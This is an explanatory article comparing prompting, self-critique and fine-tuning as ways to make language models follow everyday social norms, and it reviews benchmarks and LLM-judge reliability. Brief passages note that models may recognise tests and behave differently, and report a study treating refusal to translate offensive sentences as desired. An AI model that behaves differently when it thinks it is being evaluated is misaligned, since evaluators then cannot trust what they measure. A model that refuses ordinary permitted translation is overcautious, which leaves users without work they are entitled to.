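# Reflection at Inference Time and Fine-Tuning as Ways to Make Language Models Follow Social Norms

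## Social norms, and three ways to make a language model follow them

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, each time computing which piece is likely to come next. People use these models to write messages to colleagues, landlords and relatives, but their requests leave out much of what makes such messages acceptable. For example, someone who asks for a note declining an invitation seldom adds that it should be polite. Politeness here is a social norm, a shared expectation about what is acceptable in a situation, which other people uphold by approving or disapproving. Norm following means acting or answering as a norm requires, which is different from being able to state the norm.

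Developers can try to make a language model follow social norms by changing its input text or by training it further. They disagree about which improvements last when the situation, instructions or norms differ from the ones they planned for.

We will use one example to compare the methods. On a Thursday, a user asks an assistant to write a message telling a friend, Maya, that the user is not coming to her wedding on Saturday. The user accepted the invitation months ago. Many people consider it rude to cancel at the last minute, and expect anyone who has to do so to apologise, acknowledge the short notice and not make up an excuse. The user mentions none of these expectations in the request. The message "Can't make Saturday after all, have a great day!" would satisfy the request, and so would a far more considerate one.

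The case follows the format of *Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2020), a collection of 12,000 short narratives by crowdworkers. Each narrative has a norm, a situation, a person's intention and two actions. Both actions achieve the intention, but only one respects the norm, so a reader can judge separately whether the person succeeded and whether they acted acceptably.

### What counts as a social norm

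Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, defines a social norm by two beliefs and a preference. People who follow a norm believe that enough others in their group follow it (an empirical expectation). They also believe that enough others think they ought to follow it, and may punish them if they don't (a normative expectation). They prefer to conform on condition that both beliefs hold. Maya's guest apologises because guests in that circle generally keep their word and think badly of those who don't. In a circle where half the guests usually cancel, the curt message might offend nobody.

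A law is an explicit rule that a state lays down, with formal penalties attached. Withdrawing late from a wedding breaks a social norm but no statute, and the penalties are informal, such as gossip and a cooler friendship. Some norms also appear in law, and Setman and Kelly (2020) give the example of which side of the road people drive on. But a norm can influence behaviour without being written into law, as does the norm against standing too close to a stranger.

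Moral principles are harder to separate from social norms, and Bicchieri allows that a sharp line may not exist. Her working test is whether "everyone else does it" counts as an excuse. It is a reasonable excuse for skipping club dues but not for harming a prisoner, because people hold to moral norms whatever others do. The wedding request involves both kinds of norm. Apologising for short notice is a matter of manners, which vary, but many people would object to an invented illness even among friends who lie freely. The difference matters because much of the research tests models on stated principles, toxicity or social bias. A method that makes a model less toxic does not necessarily make it better at following social norms such as apologising for short notice.

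A preference belongs to one person. The user may want the message short, hate apologising and think wedding etiquette silly, but none of that changes what Maya expects. Yet common training methods learn from individuals' choices between answers. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) object that such methods fit a model to individuals, or an aggregate of them, and miss group dynamics. *Alignment is social*, an ICML talk abstract, similarly attributes order in human societies to shared classifications of behaviour as acceptable or unacceptable, rather than to everyone having the same or average preferences. The objection seems right about what the training data record, but it may overstate how much is lost in practice, since a rater who marks the curt message as worse is quite possibly applying a norm.

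Norms also vary with context. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) sorts this variation into features of the situation, the roles of the people in it and the surrounding culture. For example, dropping out of a wedding reception for three hundred differs from dropping out of a ceremony for six, a best man owes more than a distant cousin, and cancelling by text message may insult some families but not others.

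Following a norm is not always good, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) counts discriminatory rules against women and minorities among the many norms that are harmful or inefficient. A language model is also in an odd position with all norms, because Maya gets annoyed with the user, not the assistant. The apology therefore doesn't come from the assistant's fear of losing a friend.

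### Knowing a norm, applying it and working one out

If a user asks whether it is rude to withdraw from a wedding two days before, the question makes clear that manners are at issue, and a correct answer shows that the model can state the norm. A request for the message alone doesn't mention manners, so a model that answers the question perfectly could still write the curt line.

Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *NormAct*, designed a test of this gap for models that plan actions in simulated everyday scenes. The model gets an ordinary goal, such as reaching a place across the road, which it can achieve acceptably or unacceptably. The researchers run the same scene with no mention of norms, with a broad cue such as "traffic rules", and with the specific rule. For the wedding, the broad cue might be "mind the etiquette" and the specific one "apologise for the short notice and don't invent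 an excuse". The broad cue is more informative because a model that improves only when it gets the specific rule may simply be carrying out an instruction, while one that improves on a vague reminder must have already known the norm but not applied it.

Working out an unfamiliar norm is a different ability. Suppose that in Maya's family, guests who drop out always tell her sister and never the bride. No etiquette guide contains this rule, so an assistant with access to the family's group chat could infer it only from what happened to earlier guests, such as a warm reply to the one who wrote to the sister and no reply to the one who wrote to the bride. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute calls this ability normative competence and defines it as the ability to detect social sanctions, attribute them to specific behaviours and adjust future actions. Attribution looks like the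 hard part, because the guest who got no reply wasn't told why and may also have written late at night or misspelt the groom's name.

To isolate this ability, researchers invent rules that no model could have learned from its training text. In the study by Wynn and colleagues, a community of models shuts out any newcomer that fails to follow a rule such as replacing the word "because" with "brimble". They argue that stating the rule outright would reduce the task to following instructions. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does state the hidden norm in one condition, as a control, to separate failures to work out the norm from failures to obey it. Prompting is therefore limited in practice, because a deployer (whoever puts the model to use in a product) can write into a prompt only the norms that somebody has already noticed.

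### What a prompt changes and what training changes

A model's parameters are the numbers, usually billions of them, that fix how it turns input text into probabilities for the next piece of text. Write θ for all the parameters together, x for the input and y for an answer made up of pieces y₁, y₂ and so on. The probability of the whole answer is then a product:

p_θ(y | x) = p_θ(y₁ | x) × p_θ(y₂ | x, y₁) × p_θ(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

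To make a considerate message more probable, a developer can change x or change θ.

Prompting changes the input, x, and leaves the model's parameters as they were. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the deployer places before the conversation. For example, the deployer might write, "When a user has to let someone down, apologise, acknowledge short notice and do not invent reasons." The model computes its answer from that text and the user's request together. If the deployer deletes the instruction or replaces it with a different norm, the change takes effect in the next conversation. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that for many commercial models, deployers may have no other method available.

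Self-critique also leaves θ unchanged, and it lengthens x in stages. The model first drafts the curt line. A further instruction then tells it to compare the draft with the norms, and it generates a critique: the draft doesn't apologize, doesn't mention the two days' notice, and ends with a breezy sign-off. The draft and critique are added to the input for another pass, which might produce: "Maya, I'm so sorry to do this two days before, but I can't be there on Saturday. I know you planned around me. Can I ring you tonight?" Inference-time reflection is the broader term for any extra reasoning about norms that the model does while answering, with its parameters unchanged. When the instruction is only general ("check your answer and improve it") and the model gets no outside feedback on the draft, researchers call this intrinsic self-correction. The same parameters produce both the draft and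 the critique, so the method depends on the model noticing problems during review that it missed while writing.

Fine-tuning changes θ by training an already trained model further. Long before that Thursday, the developer collects a few thousand similar cases, such as calling off a dinner or pulling out of a shared holiday, and trains the model on them. The prompt then contains the user's request without any text about etiquette, and the model answers in one pass. If the training has worked, the answer still includes an apology. Three kinds of fine-tuning are common in this field, and they differ in what the developer has to supply.

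Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs example answers, with one good message for each request. Training adjusts θ to raise the probability of that message, token by token. The training data contains many decent withdrawals to imitate, but no bad ones labeled as bad.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs pairs of answers, one marked as better. For each answer y, let Δ(y) = log p_θ(y | x) − log p_start(y | x), which measures how far training has raised or lowered that answer's probability from its starting value. Training then minimises

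−log σ(β × [Δ(better) − Δ(worse)])

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β governs how closely training keeps the model to its starting point. The loss falls as the considerate message gains ground on the curt one. An older approach first trained a separate model to predict people's preferences and then used its scores; DPO skips that step.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own messages, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The scorer may be a model of human preferences, a fixed rule or another language model acting as judge. Bell and colleagues use a variant called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which generates several answers to the same request and rates each against the others. The results depend heavily on the scorer. If the judge favors long apologies, the model will learn to write them.

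LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, determines which parameters training changes, and a developer can combine it with SFT, DPO or RL. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every parameter, whereas LoRA freezes the original parameters and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to a large matrix W. Training changes only B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while thin matrices of width 8 hold 65,536 between them, or 0.4 per cent as many. This reduces the cost of training, and the developer can restore the old model by removing the added matrices.

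Leibo and colleagues make a similar distinction for people. In their theory, people follow norms they can put into words by reasoning deliberately in context, while norms that are hard to put into words, such as how far to stand from someone, settle into long-term memory. Because the theory models human minds on language models, the similarity is not evidence about prompts or training. It does suggest why a developer might want both, since some norms are easier to show with many examples than to state in a sentence.

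### Four kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases developers used to build a method and the cases it is later applied to. For a fine-tuned model, the original cases are the training examples. For a prompt, they are the requests its writer had in mind, which are less visible.

| Kind of shift | What differs | In the wedding case |
|---|---|---|
| New situations under the same norms | The circumstances | The examples all concerned ordinary guests; this user is the best man |
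| New norms | The expectation that applies | The examples covered cancelling; the user now asks whether to send a gift anyway |
| New task format | What the model has to produce | Training had the model label messages "rude" or "fine"; now it has to write one |
| Contrary instructions or context | Something in the input pulls against the norm | The user adds: "One line, no apology, say I have food poisoning" |

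Testing whether a model follows new norms requires test norms that don't just reword the training norms. If the data are split at random, "it's rude to cancel late" could end up in training and "you shouldn't back out at the last minute" in the test, and a model would then pass without generalizing. Emelin and colleagues avoid this by grouping their norms into 1,000 clusters by similarity and reserving the most isolated clusters for development and testing. Norms kept out of training to test generalization are called held-out norms. Bell and colleagues hold out principles less strictly, drawing them at random from the same pool as the training principles. They then test on medicine and finance, where both the requests and the principles are different. For contrary context, they supply adversarial constitutions. A constitution is a plain-language list of principles for a model to follow, and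 an adversarial constitution contains harmful principles.

Whether a case counts as a new situation or a new norm depends on how the norm is worded. The best man's withdrawal could be a new case of "don't cancel late", or it could fall under a separate norm about what a best man owes. A claim that a method generalizes to new situations therefore means little unless we know how broadly the researchers phrased the norm. Instructions that conflict with a norm add another difficulty, because people can disagree about the right response. The user is surely entitled to a short message, but it is less clear whether the model should go along with the food poisoning excuse.

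Proponents of reflection at inference time want developers to leave the model's parameters unchanged and have the model reason about stated norms as it answers. They argue that norms vary too much between places, and change too fast, to be set in training. Proponents of fine-tuning want to train the norms into the parameters, so that Maya gets her apology even when nobody has thought to ask for one. Bell and colleagues would train the model to reflect by teaching it to critique and revise its answers under many different sets of principles, and would let each deployer supply the norms.

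## How everyday norm following is tested

A useful test of norm following has to distinguish a model that acts on a norm from one that can only state it. Researchers mostly use four formats, which differ in how much they leave the model to do. The wedding request can be a test item in any of them.

### Four formats and what each can show

In the simplest format, the model labels an action acceptable or unacceptable, or rates it on a scale, and researchers compare its answers with people's. For example, a wedding guest who accepted months ago texts the bride, "Can't make Saturday after all, have a great day!" Such items are quick to write and easy to score. A model that finds nothing wrong with the message probably doesn't know the norm, but a correct answer is weaker evidence because the question already directs the model's attention to manners.

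Asking the model to choose between actions comes closer to testing its behaviour. The model gets the curt message and a considerate one and picks which to send. As in Moral Stories, both messages achieve the user's goal. But because the model doesn't have to write the considerate message, it could pick it for being longer or containing the word "sorry", and still produce the curt one when writing its own.

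In a free-answer test, the model receives the request as a user might type it and writes the message. This shows what the model does when nobody mentions manners, at least in one conversation. The answers are hard to score because many different messages to Maya would be acceptable, and somebody has to decide whether "Gutted to miss it!" counts as an apology. Some free-answer tests ask for advice instead ("I want to drop out of a friend's wedding, what should I do?"), so the question itself raises the social problem. A model might advise the user to apologise but leave the apology out of a message it drafts.

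In some tests, the model acts in a simulated setting. It might have a mock calendar, an inbox and the instruction "Get me out of Saturday". It could write to Maya, who sent the invitation, or decline in the calendar, which completes the task and sends her an automatic notice. NormAct, in which models plan everyday actions such as crossing a road, is a test of this kind. People are less likely to disagree about what a model did than about its tone, but a failure can have several causes. A model that uses the calendar may lack the norm, or it may have misunderstood what the button does. Good conduct in a simple simulation with few possible actions also may not carry over to a real inbox.

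### The older datasets and whose norms they record

Most older datasets rely on judging or choosing. For Social Chemistry 101 (2020), Forbes and colleagues collected everyday situations, partly from Reddit, and rules of thumb, which are one-sentence norms written by people. In an example given by Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues in *Where Norms and References Collide* (2026), the situation is "Asking my boyfriend to stop being friends with his ex", and the rule is that it's okay to ask a partner to stop doing something that makes you uncomfortable. The dataset has 292,000 statements with labels for how acceptable the action is.

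Emelin and colleagues built Moral Stories on Social Chemistry 101. They offered each crowdworker three of its norms, and the worker chose one and wrote a seven-sentence story around it, with two actions and a consequence for each. Workers had to pass a qualification round and were told to avoid loaded words such as "steal" when describing the actions. A validation round then cut about 14,000 stories to 12,000.

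The researchers left out controversial norms. This makes the labels cleaner, but a high score then shows only that a model can handle norms on which people broadly agree. For example, most people would accept that Maya deserves an apology but might disagree about whether a text message is good enough, and the dataset excludes questions of the second kind.

The consequences revealed which actions were moral. Emelin and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to classify actions as moral or immoral. On stories with unfamiliar norms, it was right 84 per cent of the time given only the action, 93 per cent given the norm, situation and intention as well, and 99 per cent when the consequence was added. Workers had tended to give good actions happy endings and bad actions unhappy ones, so the classifier could label an action by checking whether the ending was happy. For example,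 it could label an action immoral from "Maya doesn't speak to the guest for a month" without any knowledge of etiquette.

Emelin and colleagues also had models write the actions, which was much harder. BART, another model from that period, received the norm, situation and intention and had to write an action that respected the norm. Human raters gave these actions an average of 0.69 out of 1 for doing so. In one story, the norm was to keep pets on a leash and James wanted to tire out his border collie. A model wrote that he took the dog on long walks, but didn't mention a leash. Reranking the outputs by how well they fitted the norm and the story raised the score to 0.86. The classifier and the writer were different models, both weak by current standards, so the 93 per cent and the 0.69 aren't directly comparable. The gap is still a reason to be careful about inferring how a model will behave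 from how well it judges actions.

Other datasets cover related abilities. Social IQa (Sap et al., 2019) has multiple-choice questions about everyday interactions. A question in its style might be "How will Maya feel when she reads the message?" This tests whether a model can predict a reaction, which is useful for following a norm but is a different ability. ETHICS (Hendrycks et al., 2020) includes statements labelled as socially acceptable or not. NormBank (Ziems et al., 2023) links behaviours to the settings in which they occur.

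These datasets mostly reflect American norms. Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026), in *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment*, describe Social Chemistry 101 as covering a North American English-speaking group and Moral Stories as covering a US context. They add that researchers don't know the cultural background of Reddit's users, although Americans tend to dominate its forums. A model that scores well has learned what forum users and paid crowdworkers expect of a wedding guest, which may differ from what Maya's family expects.

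### Predicting what people approve of

A yes-or-no label hides differences of degree. Many people would find it rude to cancel on Thursday and much ruder to cancel on Saturday morning. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) captures such differences with a scale from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to get 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview. They had 555 Americans rate 50 scenarios each, which gave about 40 ratings per scenario. They then asked GPT-4.5 five times per scenario to estimate the average American rating.

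GPT-4.5's estimates explained 89 per cent of the variance in the human averages. The researchers also compared each person's ratings with those averages, and GPT-4.5 was closer to them than any of the 555 people. When its estimates were rounded to whole numbers, to match the scale people had used, it was still closer than 553 people. In August 2025 the researchers repeated the test with newer models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was closer than 98.7 per cent of people, GPT-5 was closer than 97.8 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4 was closer than 96.0 per cent.

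This comparison favors the models because the people gave their own ratings, while the models predicted an average. Someone who doesn't mind phone calls on the bus, but knows that other people do, would lose accuracy by answering honestly. Strimling and colleagues reply that people who rate appropriateness are already estimating a shared standard more than stating their personal taste. That is probably true of many ratings, but a fairer test would have asked the people to predict the average too.

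Predicting what others approve of is close to what Bicchieri calls a normative expectation, so current models probably have most of the knowledge they need to follow norms in ordinary American situations, though not all of it. For example, GPT-4.5 estimated a rating of 2.73 for reading in church, which people rated 6.43, and 3.02 for waving to a friend in one's own room, which people rated 7.72.

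Models are much worse at estimating how norms differ between countries. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four models' estimates with a survey of more than 25,000 people in 90 societies, who rated 15 behaviours in 10 situations. The models' estimates varied between societies less than half as much as the survey ratings did. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter. For each scenario, the researchers correlated the estimates with the survey ratings across societies, and the average correlation ranged from 0.23 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, where 1 would be a perfect match.

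The models placed societies more accurately on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper, possibly because people write more openly about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour. Prompting in the local language helped only modestly. None of the four models reproduced the surveyed difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, in English or in Arabic. When the prompt named no society, three models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and the United States was second closest for the fourth. An instruction such as "follow the local etiquette" might therefore achieve little, because the model may not know the local etiquette.

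In NormAd, a related test by Rao and colleagues, models judge whether behaviour in etiquette situations from 75 countries is acceptable. Eriksson and colleagues draw on NormAd and several studies of broader values to conclude that naming a country in the prompt doesn't ensure accurate answers. They also argue that yes-or-no judgements are too coarse for comparing cultures. For example, two societies can both disapprove of a late cancellation, while one sees it as a minor lapse and the other as an insult.

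### Applying a norm that nobody mentions

Suppose somebody at Maya's reception says "hand me the glass" to a robot, and there is one clean glass on the table and two dirty ones. The speaker means the clean glass if they are pouring drinks, and a dirty one if they are clearing the tables. The robot needs an unstated norm to work out which glass the speaker wants.

To build a test called SNIC, Abrams and colleagues described 120 scenes in text and showed them to 210 people, with nine or ten people answering each question. They kept the 51 scenes in which the object that fitted the norm got the most votes or tied for the most. A program then varied the objects and settings to produce 9,000 questions, 1,000 in each of nine categories. Seven categories cover a single norm, such as serving with clean items, and two cover conflicts between norms, such as whether to clear a hazard before a dirty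 item.

The researchers gave twelve models a description of each scene and a version in formal logic, which was meant to remove ambiguity about the objects. The models averaged about 44 per cent, and the best, GPT-4.1, reached 59.6 per cent. When the prompt also listed the norms, the average rose to 70.5 per cent.

| Model | Scene only (%) | Scene and list of norms (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59.6 | 99.6 |
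| GPT-4o-mini | 51.4 | 93.6 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 45.1 | 80.4 |
| Llama-3 3B | 12.0 | 26.6 |

Abrams and colleagues infer that the models lack strong knowledge of these implicit norms but can follow them when told. The results could also come from a model that knows people drink from clean glasses but doesn't connect this with the request. A broad cue like the one in NormAct would help separate the two explanations, but the test doesn't include one. The models are also fairly old and mostly small, so we can infer little from the scores about what the best current models would do without the list.

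A bigger problem with the scores is that people disagreed about the scenes too. They could select several objects, and pooling the published figures for the 51 scenes shows that they chose the expected object alone in only 50 per cent of responses, chose it along with others in 34 per cent, and left it out in 16 per cent. Agreement between people, corrected for chance, was low in every category and below zero in five of the nine. A typical person might not do much better against the same answer key than a model that scores 57 per cent, so that score may not mean the model is ignorant of norms.

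Kostiuk and colleagues tested models on longer, less artificial cases. They took 3,023 dilemmas from 347 episodes of *Sara og Monopolet*, a Danish radio programme that has run since 2003, in which a panel of usually three guests discusses listeners' problems. In one, a partner stays in touch with an ex; in another, a wife rarely takes off her headphones. Each model read a dilemma ending in a question such as "What should I do?" and wrote a free-form answer.

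To score an answer, one language model extracts the actions that it recommends or advises against, and does the same for the panel's discussion. Another model then decides which actions on the two lists match. Two scores follow:

stated agreement = matches with the same advice ÷ (all the model's actions + all the panel's actions)

explicit agreement = matches with the same advice ÷ all matches

Suppose the panel tells Maya's guest to ring her, apologise and send a gift, and warns against claiming to be ill. A model recommends ringing, apologising, claiming to be ill and offering a dinner later. Both mention ringing, apologising and claiming to be ill, but they agree only on the first two. Stated agreement is 2 ÷ (4 + 4) = 0.25, explicit agreement is 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67, and the overall score is their average, 0.46.

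Mistral Small 3.2, a model with 24 billion parameters, scored highest at 0.568. Gemma 3 27B (0.522), GPT-5 (0.521) and Gemini 3 Flash (0.516) were too close to rank, and Odin Large, from a Danish company, scored lowest at 0.484. If each action can match only one action on the other list, two identical lists get a stated agreement of only 0.5 and the highest possible average is 0.75, so the scores are not percentages of agreement.

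The ranking may also partly reflect the length of the answers. Every recommendation that the panel didn't make lowers stated agreement, even if it is sensible, and Kostiuk and colleagues observe that the larger models tended to write longer and more detailed answers. They validated individual steps of the scoring with human annotators, who found errors in 4.2 per cent of the matches, but they didn't check whether the final scores correlate with people's opinions of the answers. The reference answers are also limited, because guests on a public broadcast may avoid controversial advice and producers may choose dilemmas for entertainment. Still, the test records what Danish public figures are willing to recommend on air, which is a reasonable proxy for Danish norms, though a poor one for the norms of other societies.

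EgoNormia, which Rezaei and colleagues released in 2025, uses video instead of written descriptions. Given a video of a wedding reception, for example, a model would have to recognize from the footage that the speeches had started and that this was a bad time to ask about the parking. Strimling and colleagues describe the results from EgoNormia, NormBank and Social Chemistry 101 as mixed, with models doing well in structured scenarios but struggling when the answer depends on subtle features of the context.

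### How answers become scores

Label accuracy is the share of items on which the model's answer matches the answer key. It is only meaningful when compared with the score from guessing, which is 50 per cent when there are two options and lower in SNIC, where each scene has between five and eight objects.

Free-form answers have no answer key, so researchers use ratings or comparisons. Often, a judge rates each answer against each norm from 1 (completely violates it) to 5 (completely conforms). Researchers can average the ratings, or count every 1 or 2 as a violation and report the violation rate. Alternatively, the judge sees two methods' answers to the same request and picks the better one. A method's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins.

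The choice of score can change which assistant looks better. Suppose assistant A writes 100 messages. Ninety-five get a 5, and five get a 1 because they contain an invented illness. Assistant B writes 100 slightly stiff messages that all get a 4. A has the better average, 4.8 against 4.0, and would win about 95 per cent of direct comparisons. But 5 per cent of A's messages violate a norm, and none of B's do, so a deployer who worries mainly about offending people should prefer B.

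Win rates also depend on the baseline. Beating the curt message 95 per cent of the time isn't much of an achievement, and win rates can't be compared between studies that use different baselines.

### How well LLM judges match people

Rating thousands of answers against a dozen norms by hand is expensive, so researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that scores other models' answers. The main checks of LLM judges discussed here test them on stated principles, often with provocative prompts, rather than on everyday manners.

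*Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1 as the judge and checked it by asking 50 people to rate answers against the same two lists of principles. Its judgements of whether an answer violated a principle matched people's 89 per cent of the time for the first list and 81 per cent for the second, while people agreed with each other 85 and 80 per cent of the time. On the full five-point scale, the judge's ratings differed from people's slightly more than people's differed from each other's for the first list (1.03 points on average against 0.94), but less for the second (0.71 against 1.09).

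Agreement of 80 or 90 per cent can be easy to reach when violations are rare. If two people each flagged a tenth of the answers at random, they would agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), mostly because neither had flagged anything. A judge that never flagged an answer would agree with each of them 90 per cent of the time. The share of violations found by people that the judge also found would be a more useful measure.

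People disagree more when they have to choose the better of two answers. In the later Reflect-Reasoning study, Bell and colleagues recruited 162 people to make such choices. Individuals agreed with the majority of the other annotators 52.2 to 73.0 per cent of the time, and the low end of that range is hardly better than chance. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, agreed with the majority 73.0 to 78.9 per cent of the time. A judge can evidently predict the majority's choice better than a typical person does, as the models did with appropriateness ratings.

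The judge also preferred the researchers' own method more often than the annotators did, choosing its answers in 91.3 per cent of comparisons, while the majority of annotators chose them in 85.3 per cent. Bell and colleagues acknowledge this as a possible slight bias. The agreement figures are less impressive because both favoured the same method so often. If the judge and the annotators had chosen independently at these rates, both would have picked it in about 78 per cent of comparisons (0.853 × 0.913). That is about as much agreement as the study found, assuming the figures cover similar comparisons. The human check therefore supports the claim that the method's answers were better overall, but it gives little reason to trust the judge on any particular pair.

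Judges may also favor longer answers. In the Reflect-Reasoning study, the trained models' final answers were about twice as long as those from prompted self-critique. The researchers repeated the comparison using only pairs where the trained model's answer was shorter, and the win rates stayed about the same, so length probably doesn't explain the result. They left legal principles out of the evaluation because they had trouble validating the judge on them, which suggests a judge needs a separate check for each kind of norm.

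Researchers often pick a judge from a different company than the model they are testing, so that the judge won't favour its own style. This doesn't help much if all the models make the same mistakes. Strimling and colleagues found that the errors of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were correlated, and the four models in the study by Eriksson and colleagues largely agreed on which behaviours they understood well across cultures. If an assistant wrongly assumes that Maya's family shares American wedding manners, a judge from another company may well assume the same and give the message a 5.

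### Leaked items, split opinions and recognisable tests

A model may have seen the test items during training. Social Chemistry 101 and Moral Stories have been public for years, so a high score on either might partly reflect memorisation. Kostiuk and colleagues chose a radio programme partly because it exists mostly as audio, so its discussions are less likely to be in a model's training text. This is a sensible precaution, but they didn't measure how well it worked. The errors in the appropriateness study are some evidence against memorisation, since a model that had memorised the ratings would be unlikely to miss the one for waving to a friend by nearly five points.

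Leakage matters less when researchers compare two methods on the same starting model, because both methods benefit from whatever the model has memorised. But fine-tuning can also expose a model to the test norms. Moral Stories takes its norms from Social Chemistry 101, so a developer who trains a model on one and tests it on the other may mistake norms the model has already trained on for new ones.

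Majority labels can hide disagreement. In SNIC, the majority's choice counts as correct even in scenes where many people chose differently. Averages can hide disagreement too. An average rating of 4.5 out of 9 could mean that everyone is indifferent, or that half the people are offended and the other half see nothing wrong. An assistant should behave differently in these two cases, and might reasonably ask the user in the second. Dropping disputed items, as Emelin and colleagues did with controversial norms, makes the labels more reliable but leaves only the easier cases. It is better to keep the disputed items and report how often individual people match the label, so that readers can compare the model with a person instead of with a perfect score.

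Finally, a model may recognise a test and behave differently because of it. Kostiuk and colleagues cite two 2025 studies on this problem, so they kept signs of an evaluation out of their prompts. They didn't run the same dilemmas with such signs added, so the size of the effect on norm following remains unclear. Tests that ask for judgements are the easiest to recognise, because hardly any users ask a model to rate a message's appropriateness from 0 to 9. An ordinary request for a note to Maya is much harder to identify as a test. A modest result on requests like that is better evidence of how a model behaves in use than a near-perfect score on labelled statements.

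## The case for prompting and self-critique

Supporters of prompting point out that a hospital, a school and a games company may all build products on the same language model, and each will want it to behave differently. Bell and colleagues think fine-tuning suits large teams that prepare a model once, for general use, under broad principles such as helpfulness. Most deployers, and small communities whose manners differ from the majority's, can't collect thousands of rated answers or pay for a training run, but they can write a page of norms.

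Deployers can also change the page of norms in minutes, for example when a wedding-planning service learns that its customers find it rude to cancel by text message. Anyone can read the page, so a customer who dislikes a norm can point to the sentence that states it, which nobody can do with a norm trained into a few billion parameters. Deployers could publish the model's self-critiques too, although Bell and colleagues concede that a critique may misrepresent how the model arrived at its answer.

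The argument for self-critique is that models are better at finding faults in a finished answer than at writing a good one the first time. A model writes from left to right, so when it begins "Can't make Saturday", nothing in its input shows that the message will end without an apology. On review, the whole message is in the input, and the model can easily check whether it apologises. Bell and colleagues offer a similar explanation, though only as a likely one.

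A deployer could accept the points about variety and readability and still see no need for self-critique. Prompting alone can be very effective. GPT-4.1, for example, scored nearly perfectly on the household scenes once Abrams and colleagues had listed the norms. Self-critique is therefore worth the extra computation only if it catches enough of the violations that remain with a plain prompt.

### From one instruction to several viewpoints

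Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, asked whether a model would give less biased answers if simply told to. An earlier study had tried this on a model with 345 million parameters and found no benefit. Ganguli and colleagues used models of eight sizes, from 810 million to 175 billion parameters, all trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers people prefer.

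One of their tests was about stereotypes. In a typical question, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a cab, and the model has to say which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model that picks the grandfather is relying on a stereotype. The researchers posed the questions alone, then with a sentence asking for an unbiased answer, and then with that sentence and a request to think about how to avoid bias before answering. In the largest model, the sentence alone reduced the bias score by about 43 per cent, and the sentence and the request together reduced it by about 84 per cent.

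Ganguli and colleagues conclude that this ability appears at about 22 billion parameters. On the stereotype questions, that threshold is partly a product of the test, because smaller models had bias scores near zero without any instruction and so had little to correct. A pronoun test is more convincing. Models filled in a missing pronoun for people in 60 occupations, such as a nurse whose shift was ending. At every size, their use of "her" correlated with the real share of women in the job (at about 0.6). Asking them to avoid gender stereotypes weakened this correlation only in models with at least 22 billion parameters. When the largest model also reasoned first, the correlation fell close to zero, mostly because the model switched to "their".

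The instruction could also make a model overcorrect. In a third test, the model advised a law professor on whether to admit a student to a class, and the researchers changed only the student's race. Without the instruction, the largest model was 3 percentage points less likely to recommend a Black student than an identical white one. When told to ignore race and to reason first, it was 7 points more likely to recommend the Black student. The effect of a prompt also depends on how someone else trained the model. With the instruction but no reasoning, the same model favoured white students by 15 points after 50 steps of RLHF, and Black students by 10 points after 1,000 steps.

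These models reasoned before they answered and never reviewed a draft. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a model drafts an answer, then critiques and rewrites it for up to four rounds. The paper illustrates the idea with a person who starts an email to a colleague with "Send me the data ASAP", notices how it sounds and asks politely instead. Its seven tasks, which included chatting, improving computer code and inventing acronyms, didn't test manners. The average gain across them was about 20 percentage points.

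The gains varied widely between tasks. With GPT-4, refined conversational replies won 74.6 per cent of comparisons and first drafts won 25.4 per cent. Madaan and colleagues report this as an improvement of 49 points, which overstates the gain because two equally good methods would each win half. In mathematics, GPT-4 only improved from 92.9 per cent correct to 93.1. The models couldn't find their mistakes, and ChatGPT's feedback on 94 per cent of the maths problems was that everything looked good. When an outside source told the model that its answer was wrong, the gain rose above 5 points. Self-critique is therefore only useful for faults that the model can recognise, and a missing apology may be easier to recognise than a mistake in algebra.

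Specific feedback also worked better than generic feedback. When ChatGPT rewrote reviews to express the opposite sentiment, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. The scores for code were much closer together, at 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8. By analogy, "mention that the wedding is in two days" should help more than "be more polite", and a list of norms gives the model something specific to check.

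*Self-Reflection Makes Large Language Models Safer, Less Biased, and Ideologically Neutral* (Liu, AlDahoul and colleagues, 2024) applied reflection to toxicity, gender bias and political slant. For toxicity, the researchers collected 927 French sentences that three small models had all translated into English. They thought the models should have refused to translate the 445 that contained offensive language. They then asked each model to reflect on the translations.

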